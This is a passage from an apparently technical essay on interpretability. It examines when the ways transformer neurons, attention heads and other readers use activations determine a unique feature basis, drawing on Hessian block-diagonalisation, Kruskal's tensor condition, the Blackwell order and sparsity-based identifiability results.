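A usable test has to measure how close the subspaces are to having an adapted basis. Bhattacharjee notes that comparing ranks and null spaces in floating-point arithmetic requires a stated tolerance. For two lines at angle φ, the largest factor by which PQ − QP can stretch a vector is sin φ cos φ. This factor is 0.017 at 1 and 89 degrees and reaches its maximum of 0.5 at 45 degrees, so by this measure, nearly equal and nearly perpendicular lines are almost compatible. The factor changes smoothly with the weights, but a small change in the weights can determine whether an adapted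 basis exists.

The tolerance is again a free parameter. If it is too strict, similar directions always count as separate, and if it is too loose, directions that readers use differently merge. It also can't depend only on the angles between subspaces, because a head may stretch one direction far more than another. Discarding the weakly stretched directions would make the subspaces smaller and an adapted basis easier to find, but in Franco and colleagues' experiments those directions often contributed most to a head's attention score.

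## Nonlinear and noisy readers

Many of a transformer's readers, including its MLP neurons, are nonlinear. The set version of the refinement applies to these readers unchanged because it only compares outputs. Coordinates are harder to handle because a nonlinear reader can make the effect of one coordinate depend on the value of another, while a linear reader either uses a coordinate or ignores it.

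### Functions that split into sums

Compare f(x) = x₁² + sin x₂ with g(x) = x₁x₂. Both depend on two coordinates. In f, a given change in x₂ moves the output by the same amount whatever x₁ is, so f is a function of x₁ plus a function of x₂. No such sum equals g. One candidate for a nonlinear reader's own decomposition is therefore the way its function splits into a sum of functions of fewer variables,

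$$f(x)=\sum_{u\in S} f_u(x_u)$$

where each u is a small group of coordinates and x_u contains the entries of x in that group. Ba, Melnyk and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse additive function decompositions facing basis transforms*, study these splits and look for changes of basis that make them possible.

The terms of such a sum are not unique, because a constant can move from one term to another. The anchored decomposition removes this freedom by measuring everything from a fixed reference point c. With two variables, the part of f that belongs to neither variable alone is

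$$f_{12}(x)=f(x_1,x_2)-f(x_1,c_2)-f(c_1,x_2)+f(c_1,c_2)=\int_{c_1}^{x_1}\!\!\int_{c_2}^{x_2}\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial s\,\partial t}\,dt\,ds$$

The integral gives a test for interaction, because f₁₂ is zero everywhere exactly when the mixed second derivative is. If the derivative is small, so is f₁₂. Ba and colleagues prove more generally that if the mixed derivative in coordinates i and j is zero everywhere, no term of the decomposition contains both i and j. In each remaining term, every pair of coordinates therefore interacts.

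Second derivatives show which pairs of coordinates interact, but not how many coordinates interact at once. In both x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₁x₃ and x₁x₂x₃, every pair interacts, but only the first function is a sum of two-variable terms.

Whether a function splits also depends on the basis. One example in the same paper is sin(5u₁·x) + sin(5u₂·x), where u₁ and u₂ are perpendicular directions at 45 degrees to the axes. This function does not split in the original coordinates, but in coordinates along u₁ and u₂ it is a sum of two one-variable functions. To find such directions, the method first discards every direction that is perpendicular to the gradient of f at every point, since these directions never affect f. For a linear reader, the gradients span the row space, so this step extends the row-space calculation to nonlinear readers.

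However, whether a reader's function splits additively depends on more than how it partitions activations. The functions x₁² + x₂² and exp(x₁² + x₂²) both group activations into circles around the origin, but the first is a sum of one-variable terms and the second has no such split in any orthonormal basis. This matters for attention, where the head exponentiates its scores before normalising them. Contributions that add in the score multiply in the attention weight, so the decomposition depends on whether the score or the weight counts as the reader's output.

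### Block-diagonal Hessians

The Hessian H(x) of a reader is the matrix of its second derivatives at the activation x. If U is an orthogonal matrix and x = Uz, the Hessian in the new coordinates z is UᵀH(x)U. The reader's function splits into a sum over separate, non-overlapping groups of these coordinates exactly when all its Hessians are block-diagonal, with one block per group. For several readers, one can collect Hessians H₁, …, H_N from all of them at many activations and look for a single U such that

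$$U^{\top}H_nU=\begin{pmatrix}B_{n,1}&&\\&\ddots&\\&&B_{n,K}\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{for every }n$$

The finest version of this splits each block as far as possible. Ba and colleagues prove that any two finest versions have the same number and sizes of blocks, and that matching blocks differ only by an orthogonal change of basis within the block.

The theorem describes the contents of the blocks but does not always determine which subspaces they occupy. For example, a reader that computes the squared length of x has the Hessian 2I at every point, where I is the identity matrix. This Hessian splits into one-dimensional blocks in every orthonormal basis, so it does not single out any of them. The subspaces are unique only if no two blocks have the same contents.

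To compute the blocks, one solves the linear equations AH_n = H_nA for every Hessian H_n and takes the eigenvectors U of a random symmetric solution A. With probability one, these give a finest block-diagonalisation. Measured Hessians contain errors, so Ba and colleagues use a relaxed condition from earlier work, in which AH_n − H_nA may have size up to δ, another tolerance that someone has to choose. An entry of UᵀH_nU that couples eigenvectors i and j is then at most δ/|λᵢ − λⱼ| in size, where the λ's are eigenvalues of A. The blocks separate cleanly only if these eigenvalues are far apart compared with δ.

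Block-diagonalisation gives a common coarsening of the readers' blocks, not their common refinement. Suppose reader A computes x₁²x₂ and reader B computes x₂x₃². A's blocks are {1, 2} and {3}, and B's are {1} and {2, 3}. The common refinement has three blocks, one per coordinate. Block-diagonalisation leaves a single block {1, 2, 3}, because A mixes coordinates 1 and 2 and B mixes coordinates 2 and 3. Block-diagonalisation finds parts of the activation that one can study separately because no reader mixes them.

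For matrices in general position, there is only one such part. If H₁ has distinct eigenvalues, any matrix that commutes with it is diagonal in H₁'s eigenbasis. If H₂ also has a nonzero entry between every pair of those eigenvectors, a matrix that commutes with both must have equal diagonal entries, so it is a multiple of the identity. Replacing the orthogonal U with any invertible S doesn't help if the matrices transform as S⁻¹HS. *Algorithms for Simultaneous Block Triangularization and Block Diagonalization of Sets of Matrices* (Al-Dweik, Ghanam et al., 2022) proves that an invertible S can split a set of matrices this way exactly when some matrix with at least two distinct eigenvalues commutes with all of them. Two generic Hessians, which could come from one reader at two activations, are therefore enough to leave the whole activation space undivided.

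A neuron's Hessian is much simpler. For σ(w·x + b), it is σ″(w·x + b)wwᵀ, a multiple of the same matrix at every activation. Two neurons fall into the same block whenever their input directions are not perpendicular, and chains of such neurons form larger blocks. The 3,072 neurons in a layer of GPT-2 small would therefore form one block unless their input directions split into mutually perpendicular groups. The test applies to GPT-2 because its neurons use the GELU, which is smooth. The test fails for ReLU neurons because their second derivative is zero wherever it exists.

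Panahi, Amaya and colleagues (2021), in *Failure of the simultaneous block diagonalization technique*, measured how often random matrices split into smaller blocks. Their networks are graphs of coupled dynamical systems, not neural networks, and they wanted to divide the question of whether the systems stay synchronised into smaller independent questions. Each graph has a Laplacian, a symmetric matrix whose rows each sum to zero. The vector of ones is an eigenvector of every Laplacian, so the Laplacians of N-node graphs always split trivially into a block of size 1 and a block of size N − 1.

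The team drew pairs of random graphs with 10 to 50 nodes, using three standard procedures, and computed the finest joint split of each pair. The split was trivial over most of the range of settings. The exceptions were very sparse or very dense graphs, which contain isolated nodes or fully connected groups, and graphs close to a regular lattice, which share much of their structure. A second test used a 34-node graph with four groups of nodes. Its five matrices split into blocks of 4 and 30, which is again the trivial result.

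Panahi and colleagues acknowledge the objection that random networks are a poor test of the technique, and report moderate success on real network topologies in other work. The objection also applies to readers, since trained weights are not random. But the graphs that split did so because of exact structure, such as isolated nodes, and trained weights rarely have exact structure.

### Three quadratic readers

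The simplest nonlinear readers are quadratic. They compute xᵀQx for a symmetric matrix Q, and their Hessian is 2Q at every activation. Take three of them on a plane:

$$Q_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad Q_2=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad Q_3=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Their outputs are x₁² + 2x₂², 2x₁x₂ and x₁² + x₂². Since Q₁Q₂ ≠ Q₂Q₁, no orthonormal basis makes both Q₁ and Q₂ diagonal. A basis of two non-perpendicular vectors does, however. Let v₊ = (1, 1/√2) and v₋ = (1, −1/√2), which are about 70.5 degrees apart. If x = c₊v₊ + c₋v₋, then

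$$x^{\top}Q_1x=2c_+^2+2c_-^2,\qquad x^{\top}Q_2x=\sqrt2\,(c_+^2-c_-^2),\qquad x^{\top}Q_3x=\tfrac32c_+^2+\tfrac32c_-^2+c_+c_-$$

The first two readers use the squares of the two coordinates separately, but the third has a mixed term, c₊c₋. No basis removes the mixed terms from all three readers, because v₊ and v₋ are the only directions, up to scale, that remove them from both Q₁ and Q₂.

Fang, Huang and Huang (2025), in *Simultaneous Block Diagonalization of a Set of Symmetric Matrices via Congruence*, give a test for any number of quadratic forms. The change of basis here is a congruence, which turns Q into PᵀQP for an invertible matrix P. Their test uses the matrices X for which every QᵢX is symmetric. The forms split into blocks exactly when one of these X, other than zero and the identity, equals its own square. For Q₁ and Q₂, the candidates are

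$$X=\begin{pmatrix}a&2c\\c&a\end{pmatrix}$$

When a = ½ and c = ±1/(2√2), the two matrices X satisfy X² = X and project onto the lines through v₊ and v₋. If Q₃X must also be symmetric, then c = 0 and X is a multiple of the identity, so the three forms cannot all be split together.

The squared length Q₃ = x₁² + x₂² has no mixed term in the coordinates of a basis exactly when the basis vectors are perpendicular. Adding Q₃ to the readers is therefore the same as requiring an orthonormal basis, up to the lengths of the basis vectors. Q₃ alone splits in every orthonormal basis, but no basis splits Q₁, Q₂ and Q₃ together.

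Even two quadratic readers can fail to share a basis, whereas two linear readers always share one. For example, x₁² − x₂² and 2x₁x₂, the real and imaginary parts of (x₁ + ix₂)², share no basis. The matrices in the test for this pair multiply like complex numbers, and the only complex numbers equal to their own square are 0 and 1. Two quadratic readers always share a basis if one of them is positive for every nonzero x, as Q₁ is.

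A common set of directions exists for the three readers if the set can have more directions than there are dimensions. With a = x₁, b = x₂ and c = x₁ + x₂, each reader is a weighted sum of a², b² and c². But other triples of directions work too. The table compares a, b and c with the readings p, q and r along three directions 60 degrees apart, where p = x₁, q = (x₁ + √3x₂)/2 and r = (−x₁ + √3x₂)/2.

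| Reader | Directions e₁, e₂, e₁ + e₂ | Directions 60 degrees apart |
|---|---|---|
| Q₁ | a² + 2b² | (p² + 4q² + 4r²)/3 |
| Q₂ | c² − a² − b² | 2(q² − r²)/√3 |
| Q₃ | a² + b² | 2(p² + q² + r²)/3 |

A quadratic function on the plane has three coefficients, those of x₁², x₂² and x₁x₂. For any three directions, no two of them parallel, the squares of the readings are linearly independent, so their linear combinations give every quadratic function. These readers therefore determine that there are three directions, but not which three.

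### Stacked readers and Kruskal's condition

The same question arises in any dimension. Stack the matrices Q₁, …, Q_n of n quadratic readers into a d × d × n array and look for the smallest number R of directions a₁, …, a_R such that

$$Q_k=\sum_{r=1}^{R}c_{kr}\,a_ra_r^{\top}\quad\text{for every }k$$

This is a tensor decomposition in which each reader is a weighted sum of the squared readings (a_r·x)², and c_kr is the weight of direction r in reader k. If the directions are linearly independent, they form a shared basis like the one for Q₁ and Q₂. If R is larger than d, they form an overcomplete dictionary, as in superposition.

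A single matrix has many decompositions of this kind, but a stack can have just one. Joseph Kruskal published the classic condition for this in 1977. The k-rank of a list of vectors is the largest k for which every choice of k vectors from the list is linearly independent. An array with R terms of the form a_r ⊗ b_r ⊗ c_r has no other decomposition into R terms, apart from reordering and rescaling, if

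$$k_A+k_B+k_C\ge 2R+2$$

where k_A, k_B and k_C are the k-ranks of the three lists. For quadratic readers, the a's and b's are the same.

For Q₁ and Q₂ alone, R = 2 and all three k-ranks are 2, so their sum is 6, exactly what Kruskal's condition requires. The basis v₊, v₋ is therefore unique. With Q₃ added, R = 3 and the condition requires 8. Vectors in a plane have a k-rank of at most 2, and the weights have a k-rank of 3, so the sum is at most 2 + 2 + 3 = 7. The two sets of directions in the table prove that this decomposition is ambiguous. Failing Kruskal's condition would not prove it, because the condition is sufficient for uniqueness but not always necessary.

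Kruskal's condition also applies to attention heads, and can show that several heads together determine features that the singular value decomposition of one head doesn't recover. In the earlier example, Ω = x₁y₁ᵀ + x₂y₂ᵀ with x₁ and x₂ 60 degrees apart, and the singular vectors matched neither feature. Suppose a second head has the matrix x₁y₁ᵀ + 3x₂y₂ᵀ. The stack of the two matrices has R = 2 and three k-ranks of 2, so its decomposition is unique and its directions are the features. The second head helps because it weights the two feature pairs in a different ratio, which a copy of the first head, rescaled or not, wouldn't do.

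Kruskal's condition also allows superposition. If the directions are in general position and there are at least R readers with sufficiently varied weights, the condition becomes 2d + R ≥ 2R + 2, so R can be as large as 2d − 2. For a 768-dimensional activation, that is 1,534 directions. Larger dictionaries may also be unique, but the condition does not guarantee it.

Bilinear MLPs have readers of exactly this form. Each neuron multiplies two linear functions of the activation x, (w·x)(v·x), as in the gated MLPs of many current models but without the elementwise nonlinearity. Any linear readout of the layer's output is therefore a quadratic function of x, and its matrix Q can be computed directly from the weights, without estimating Hessians from data.

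A single bilinear neuron still leaves its directions ambiguous, because

$$(w\cdot x)(v\cdot x)=\tfrac14\big((w+v)\cdot x\big)^2-\tfrac14\big((w-v)\cdot x\big)^2$$

A bilinear neuron computes (w·x)(v·x), which equals ¼((w + v)·x)² − ¼((w − v)·x)². Doubling w and halving v changes the directions w + v and w − v but not the function, so the neuron could contribute w and v, or any of infinitely many pairs of squared directions. Stacking the neuron with other readers in a tensor removes the ambiguity if the tensor satisfies a uniqueness condition such as Kruskal's.

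For an ordinary MLP with smooth neurons, the Hessian of any linear readout has the same structure. At the activation x, it is a sum of terms c_rσ″(w_r·x + b_r)w_rw_rᵀ, one per neuron, so the Hessians at different activations are the differently weighted matrices that the decomposition needs.

### Readers with a tolerance

If activations x and y count as the same for a reader when its outputs differ by at most ε, the result is a tolerance relation, which does not sort activations into classes. With ε = 1 and outputs of 0, 0.6 and 1.2, the first activation matches the second and the second matches the third, but the first and third do not match.

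One way to recover classes is to follow chains of matching activations, which puts all three activations in one class. This merges too much. If 101 activations give the outputs 0.00, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1.00, and ε is slightly above 0.01, they all fall into one class, although the outputs at the two ends differ by nearly 100ε. Another way is to keep every maximal group of activations that all match one another. In the three-output example, these groups are {0, 0.6} and {0.6, 1.2}, which overlap, so an activation can belong to more than one cell.

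Rounding does give a partition, but the result depends on where the boundaries are. Intervals of width 1 starting at 0 group 0.6 with 0, while intervals starting at 0.5 group it with 1.2. The problem gets worse with thousands of readers. Suppose each of the 18,648 readers above the middle of GPT-2 small gives one number, and a tiny change to the activation moves each number by a thousandth of an interval. If the boundaries lie at random, about 19 of the numbers cross one on average, so the original and changed activations almost certainly end up in different cells.

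Being within ε for every reader is also a tolerance relation, and it is as well defined as the exact refinement. The refinement can therefore still be given as a list of pairs that every reader treats alike to within its tolerance, but it no longer divides into cells. Each reader needs its own ε, because a difference of 0.1 in a neuron's sum may affect the network's output more or less than a difference of 0.1 in an attention score.

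### Noisy readers and the Blackwell order

Imprecise reading can also be described as noise. A transformer's readers are deterministic, so the noise has to represent something else, such as interference from other features in superposition or whatever later layers add before a reader gets the activation. A noisy reader is a channel, which assigns a probability to each possible output for each state of the activation.

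To define the refinement of noisy readers, we need to say when one channel preserves everything that another does. Channel μ is a garbling of channel κ if one can produce μ's output by processing κ's output, possibly at random, without access to the state. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) explains David Blackwell's theorem that μ is a garbling of κ exactly when an agent who sees κ's output can get at least as much reward on average as one who sees μ's, whatever the decision and the rewards. When μ is a garbling of κ, κ is above μ in the Blackwell order.

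Without noise, garbling means merging classes, so the Blackwell order reduces to ordering partitions by fineness. The common refinement is the least upper bound of the readers in this order. The natural definition of the refinement for noisy readers is therefore their least upper bound in the Blackwell order.

With only two states, such as "French" and "not French", any two channels have a least upper bound. Each channel corresponds to a region in the plane, the set of all pairs of hit rate and false-alarm rate that a yes-or-no rule based on its output can achieve. One channel is above another when its region contains the other's. *The Blackwell relation defines no lattice* (Bertschinger and Rauh, 2013) shows that the convex hull of two such regions is the region of some channel, and that channel is the least upper bound of the original two.

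This fails with three states. Their counterexample is easiest to follow as three noisy detectors, where detector i fires with probability 5/6 in state i and 1/3 in each of the others. Two further channels, A and B, each output the correct state with probability 2/3. Otherwise, A outputs the previous state and B the next, in cyclic order.

| State | Output of A | Output of B | Detector 1 fires |
|---|---|---|---|
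| 1 | 1 (2/3) or 3 (1/3) | 1 (2/3) or 2 (1/3) | 5/6 |
| 2 | 2 (2/3) or 1 (1/3) | 2 (2/3) or 3 (1/3) | 1/3 |
| 3 | 3 (2/3) or 2 (1/3) | 3 (2/3) or 1 (1/3) | 1/3 |

Either channel can imitate detector 1. A rule for A's output is to fire on "1", fire half the time on "3", and never fire on "2". This rule fires with probability 2/3 + 1/6 = 5/6 in state 1 and 1/3 in the other states. The same rule works for B's output with "2" and "3" exchanged. By symmetry, A and B can also imitate the other two detectors, so both are upper bounds of all three.

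The three detectors have no least upper bound, because no channel is above all three and below both A and B. Each yes-or-no rule that a channel supports has a probability of "yes" in each of the three states, so it is a point in a cube, and the rules for one channel fill a solid called a zonotope. A channel can follow all the rules of any channel it can imitate, so the zonotope of a least upper bound would lie inside the zonotopes of both A and B. It would also contain the points for the three detectors and their opposites.

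Those requirements leave only one possible solid, the overlap of A's and B's zonotopes, which is a double pyramid on a hexagonal base with 12 triangular faces. A face of a zonotope must look the same after a half-turn, and a triangle doesn't. The overlap is therefore not the zonotope of any channel, so the three detectors have no least upper bound. Without noise, detector i would show whether the state is i, and the detectors' common refinement would be the partition into three states.

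Comparing two channels on yes-or-no decisions also does not settle which is more informative once there are three states. In another example from Bertschinger and Rauh, one channel outputs the true state half the time and a blank otherwise, and a second always outputs a state that is not the true one. The first channel can match the second on every yes-or-no decision. But suppose an agent must pick a state, and gets a small reward for a wrong state and a large penalty for the true one. The agent can always avoid the penalty by picking the second channel's output, but has to guess when the first channel gives a blank. Testing one concept at a time could therefore rank two readers wrongly.

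Merging states can improve a noisy reader, as an example from Rauh and colleagues shows. States 0, 1 and 2 have probabilities 3/8, 3/8 and 1/4. A reader always outputs 0 in state 0 and 1 in state 2, and in state 1 it outputs 1 two times out of three. An agent acting on this output earns 1 for the first action in state 1, 1 for the second action in state 2, and nothing otherwise. Its best strategy earns 3/8 on average. If we randomise between states 0 and 1 before the reader sees them, it outputs 0 two times out of three in both. The average then rises to 1/2, because the output no longer distinguishes state 0, where neither action earns anything, from state 1. This happens even though merging never increases the mutual information between state and output. The guarantee that a coarser description cannot help holds for noiseless readers but not for noisy ones.

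Two linear readers with Gaussian noise are enough to show why a least upper bound can be missing. Suppose one reads x₁ and the other reads x₂, each with noise of variance 1. If the noises are independent, the two outputs together give both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ with noise of variance 2. If the noises have a correlation of −½, the outputs give the sum with variance 1 and the difference with variance 3. Both pairs of outputs are upper bounds, since each contains the two original readings, but neither pair can be simulated from the other.

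No Gaussian linear channel is a least upper bound of the two readers. Such a channel would have to give x₁ and x₂ with noises n₁ and n₂ of variance at most 1 each. The variances of n₁ + n₂ and n₁ − n₂ always add up to twice the sum of the individual variances, which here is at most 4. But the independent pair and the correlated pair would both have to be able to imitate the channel. The first condition requires n₁ + n₂ to have variance at least 2, and the second requires n₁ − n₂ to have variance at least 3, so the two variances would have to add up to at least 5.

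The error in a combination of the readers' outputs depends on how their individual errors are correlated, which can't be determined from each reader separately. If the noise represents interference from other features, the correlation depends on both the network's weights and which features tend to occur together in the text.

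## When sparse and varied readers fix a unique basis

In an adapted basis, each reader's output determines every coordinate it uses. A neuron that reads f₁ + f₂ fails this condition in the basis of f₁ and f₂. We can instead drop the condition and look for a basis in which readers use the fewest coordinates on average. For any finite set of readers, such a basis always exists, because the total number of coordinates used is a whole number and so has a minimum. Research on multi-task learning gives conditions under which this basis is unique.

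### Many tasks that each use a few factors

In *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity*, Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues (2023) study a model that learns one representation for many prediction tasks. Each input u, such as an image, has m true factors f(u) = (f₁(u), …, f_m(u)), such as the colour and size of an object. Each task has its own k × m matrix W, and its label y follows a distribution p(y; Wf(u)), for example a Gaussian centred on Wf(u). If column j of W is zero, the label does not depend on factor j. The factors with nonzero columns form the task's support, S. The learner observes inputs and labels but not factors, matrices or supports.

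Accurate predictions alone can't recover the factors. For any invertible matrix L, the representation L⁻¹f with readouts WL predicts exactly the same labels as f with readouts W. The paper therefore limits how many coordinates each readout may use, and chooses the encoder f̂ by solving

$$\min_{\hat f}\ \mathbb{E}_{W}\,\mathbb{E}_{u,y}\big[-\log p(y;\hat W\hat f(u))\big],\qquad \hat W\in\arg\min_{\|\tilde W\|_0\le\|W\|_0}\mathbb{E}_{u,y}\big[-\log p(y;\tilde W\hat f(u))\big]$$

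where ‖W‖₀ is the number of nonzero columns. For every task, Ŵ is the best readout that uses no more coordinates of f̂ than the true readout uses factors. The theorem is that any solution equals f up to the order and scale of the factors, provided that the encoder is continuous and five assumptions hold.

| Assumption | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiable output | KL(p(y; η) ‖ p(y; η′)) = 0 implies η = η′ | The distribution of labels determines the readout's output |
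| Varied factors | Some inputs u₁, …, u_m make the matrix with columns f(u₁), …, f(u_m) invertible | The factors vary in all m dimensions |
| Varied tasks | Some m rows of readout matrices are linearly independent | The tasks together use all m dimensions |
| Variation within supports | For every support S that occurs and every vector a ≠ 0, W_S a = 0 has probability zero among tasks with support S | No fixed combination of the columns in S cancels |
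| Variation between supports | For every factor j, the union of all supports without j is {1, …, m} \ {j} | The tasks that ignore j together use every other factor |

Here W_S consists of the columns of W indexed by S. With one output per task, variation within supports holds if, for example, the weights on S have a Gaussian distribution with a full-rank covariance. It fails if the weights stay within a smaller subspace. It also fails if a single weight vector on two or more factors has positive probability, because some a is perpendicular to that vector. Variation between supports holds exactly when, for any two factors i and j, some task uses i and ignores j.

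The first three assumptions give f = Lf̂ and Ŵ = WL for some invertible L. The other two ensure that L only reorders and rescales the factors. Since L is invertible, each factor j can be paired with its own column of L that has a nonzero entry for j. Let N_j be the set of all factors with nonzero entries in that column. A task that uses any factor in N_j also uses the paired learned coordinate, because the weights almost never cancel. Every task that uses j therefore uses this coordinate, so the learned readouts can't be sparser on average than the true ones. They are equally sparse only if, for each j, every task that doesn't use j uses no factor in N_j. If the tasks that don't use j together use every other factor, N_j contains only j.

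The true factors therefore minimise the average number of coordinates per task. This helps with the refinement because one can look for the sparsest basis without knowing how sparse the true readouts are.

### The support condition for three factors

With three factors, the condition on supports is easy to check by hand. The second column of the table lists the factors that the tasks without j need to cover. The remaining columns list the factors those tasks do cover, for three sets of supports.

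| Factor j | Needed | {1,2}, {2,3}, {1,3} | {1,2}, {3} | {1,2}, {2,3} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {2,3} | {2,3} | {3} | {2,3} |
| 2 | {1,3} | {1,3} | {3} | none |
| 3 | {1,2} | {1,2} | {1,2} | {1,2} |

The supports {1,2}, {2,3} and {1,3} meet the condition for every factor, so they separate all three. With only {1,2} and {3}, factor 3 is still determined, but factors 1 and 2 stay mixed. Every task uses both or neither, so f₁ + f₂ and f₁ − f₂ work as well for these tasks as f₁ and f₂ do. Lachapelle and colleagues conjecture that groups of factors generally stay mixed when the condition fails. A refinement built from such readers should return the plane of factors 1 and 2 as one block, since the readers provide no basis for choosing a pair of axes within it.

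Readers A and B of the earlier three-axis example have supports {1,2} and {2,3}, which determine factor 2 but allow f₁ + 5f₂ to replace f₁. The proof shows that the learned version of factor i can contain some of factor j exactly when every task that uses i also uses j. If this holds for no pair of distinct factors, the directions of an adapted basis are unique up to order and scale.

### A finite number of readers

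The theorem assumes infinitely many tasks, whereas a network has a fixed list of readers. Lachapelle and colleagues show what can go wrong with three readouts, f₁ + f₂, f₁ + f₃ and f₂ + f₃. Their supports meet the condition between supports, but there is no variation within each support. Define g₁, g₂ and g₃ by

$$f_1=3g_1-g_2-g_3,\qquad f_2=-g_1+g_2+3g_3,\qquad f_3=g_1+3g_2+g_3$$

The readouts become 2g₁ + 2g₃, 4g₁ + 2g₂ and 4g₂ + 4g₃. Each still uses two coordinates, although every g is a mixture of all three factors. A basis made of the three sums themselves is even sparser, because each readout then uses only one coordinate.

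A counting argument, which is not in the paper, shows how many readers are enough. Suppose each reader computes one weighted sum of factors, with weights drawn independently from a continuous distribution. A coordinate that mixes the factors in a set N can drop out of a readout if the weights happen to cancel. A mixture of n factors has n − 1 free ratios, and each such cancellation fixes one of them, so the coordinate can drop out of at most n − 1 readouts this way. The true factors are therefore the unique sparsest basis if, for every set N of n ≥ 2 factors and every j in N, at least n readers use some factor in N but not j. For the three supports above, three readers per support, nine in total, meet this condition.

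Fixing the basis takes fewer attention heads than neurons. A query matrix in GPT-2 small produces 64 numbers at once. If a head uses at most 64 factors and its columns for them are linearly independent, no combination of those columns cancels, so one head per support is enough. The output then determines every factor the head uses, as in an adapted basis. Mixing the 64 numbers with an invertible matrix doesn't change the count of nonzero columns, so the arbitrary choice of coordinates for a head's query space doesn't matter.

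The condition between supports is easy to meet if readers choose their factors independently. If each of T tasks uses each of m factors with probability p, Lachapelle and colleagues bound the chance of failure by m(m − 1)(1 − p(1 − p))^T. Suppose there are 768 factors and the tasks are the 3,072 neurons of one GPT-2 small layer. If each neuron uses each factor with probability 1%, or about eight factors on average, the bound is about 3 in 100 million. But independence is a generous assumption. If every reader that responds to French text also responds to accented letters, adding more readers of the same kind won't separate the two.

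### The 3D Shapes experiment

Lachapelle and colleagues tested the theory on 3D Shapes, synthetic images that vary in six factors: the colours of the floor, wall and object, and the object's scale, shape and orientation. Each task had 50 images, each labelled with a weighted sum of the factors plus noise. Each factor entered a task with probability one half, and its weight was drawn from a Gaussian. They trained a small convolutional network as the encoder and generated new tasks throughout training. Optimizing under the limit on nonzero columns is intractable, so they replaced the limit with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, scaled by a constant λ.

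Each method's score was the average absolute correlation between its learned coordinates and the true factors under the best pairing. With uncorrelated factors, the sparse method scored 0.99, and training without any penalty scored 0.63. With a correlation of 0.9 between factors, the sparse method scored 0.96, against 0.79 for a penalty on squared weights, which doesn't favour zeros. Independent component analysis, a standard method that assumes independent factors, did much worse as correlations rose. Except at very large λ, a linear map recovered the factors from every method's representation. The sparsity penalty therefore contributed the choice of axes, which the refinement needs.

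Other experiments tested cases that violate the assumptions. When every task used all six factors, the sparse method did worse than the squared penalty. When the only supports were {1,2}, {3,4} and {5,6}, the score stayed fairly high, but this is weak evidence of separation because an even mixture of two uncorrelated factors still has a correlation of 0.71 with each. In a more encouraging test, every factor had a nonzero weight in every task, drawn from a Laplace distribution so that many weights were small. Performance barely changed, which matters because trained weights rarely contain exact zeros.

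The penalty brings back a free parameter, λ. The highlighted scores are for the best λ, and the paper doesn't study how to choose it. Held-out accuracy can't guide the choice, because mixed and separated coordinates predict equally well.

### From tasks to a network's readers

In a network, the activation x takes the place of the input, and each reader takes the place of a task. Stack the rows of all the readers' matrices into one matrix M. A basis with read directions b₁, …, b_d as the rows of B turns the theorem's question into a factorisation of the weights:

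$$M=WB,\qquad B\ \text{invertible},\qquad W\ \text{with as few nonzero reader–coordinate pairs as possible}$$

The data matter only in that activations must vary in every direction, so strongly correlated features, which are common in language, are no obstacle.

Not every solution is informative. If the 3,072 neuron directions of one GPT-2 small layer were in general position, any 768 neurons could supply the basis and use one coordinate each. The other 2,304 would use all 768, for an average of about 576. No basis would do better, because changing one coordinate of the activation would leave at most 767 neurons unaffected. At least as many bases would tie for best as there are ways to choose 768 neurons from 3,072. A unique and meaningful basis therefore requires the trained weights to allow far fewer than 576 coordinates per neuron. The evidence for such sparse reading in language models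 is indirect, such as Liu and Deng's finding that a typical query specialist matters strongly to only a few heads.

Readers are only partly linear in x, because x is rescaled before each read and because readers in later layers also receive nonlinear functions of x from the layers in between. Lachapelle and colleagues leave nonlinear readouts to future work.

Superposition breaks the theorem more directly. If the activation has d dimensions and stores m > d factors as x = Ac, a linear reader Mx has weights MA on the factors. MA has rank at most d, so no m of its rows can be linearly independent, and the assumption of varied tasks fails. In the one-number example h = f₁ − f₂, every linear reader weights f₁ and f₂ in the ratio 1 to −1. Quadratic readers are less restricted, since Kruskal's condition allows up to 2d − 2 directions.

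Later work confirms that the number of dimensions matters. *Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) studies classifiers whose label probabilities depend on n′ independent linear combinations of hidden variables. If the representation has at least n′ dimensions, the part of the optimal representation that the output layer reads is linear in the hidden variables. If it has fewer, the optimal representation is generically nonlinear. In tests with n′ = 8, between 2 and 10 dimensions, and three distributions of hidden variables, nonlinear encoders had lower loss than linear ones below 8 dimensions, and both came close to the optimum from 8 upwards. A network with too few dimensions may therefore store its factors in a form that no linear basis describes.

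Assumptions about the causal structure of tasks can replace sparsity. *Leveraging Task Structures for Improved Identifiability in Neural Network Representations* (Chen, Horwood and colleagues, 2023) shows that the factors can be recovered up to a linear map if there are as many linearly independent tasks as factors. If, in addition, some factors cause each task's label, others are effects of it, and the division changes between tasks, the factors are determined up to order and scale. In synthetic tests with a linear mixture, 200 tasks gave average correlations of about 0.99 or higher for up to 50 factors, whereas the paper reports that the experiments on sparse tasks needed more than 100,000.

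That saving doesn't apply to readers, because what a later neuron computes has no effect on the activation it reads. The figure of 100,000 is also less worrying for a network, because those experiments had to learn an encoder from images and noisy labels, while a network's read weights are known exactly. But Chen and colleagues also trained models on real data, to predict 80 properties of superconductors, and measured how well the learned factors agreed across random seeds. Agreement was 0.99 with 5 factors, 0.97 with 10, 0.85 with 20 and 0.46 with 40. They infer that the 80 tasks contain at most 10 to 20 independent ones. Thousands of readers could likewise amount to far fewer distinct ones, especially since heads in a layer come to share much of their key subspaces.

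### What sparse activations guarantee without readers

SAEs rely on a different kind of sparsity, in which each input activates few features. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, ask when two SAEs trained on the same data must agree. They first prove that a stable dictionary isn't enough to guarantee agreement, because for some dictionaries a second encoder can reach the same reconstruction accuracy while activating different latents on some inputs.

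The positive theorem requires low reconstruction error and three further conditions. First, any combination of the latents active on two inputs must keep roughly the same length when decoded, so that their directions are not nearly linearly dependent. Second, the values of the active latents must vary enough. Third, the sets of active latents must vary enough that any latent i is sometimes the only one two inputs share, and that for any i and j there are pairs of inputs that share no latent, one using i and the other j. Under these conditions, two SAEs have nearly the same dictionaries and codes up to order and sign, and the difference goes to zero with the reconstruction error.

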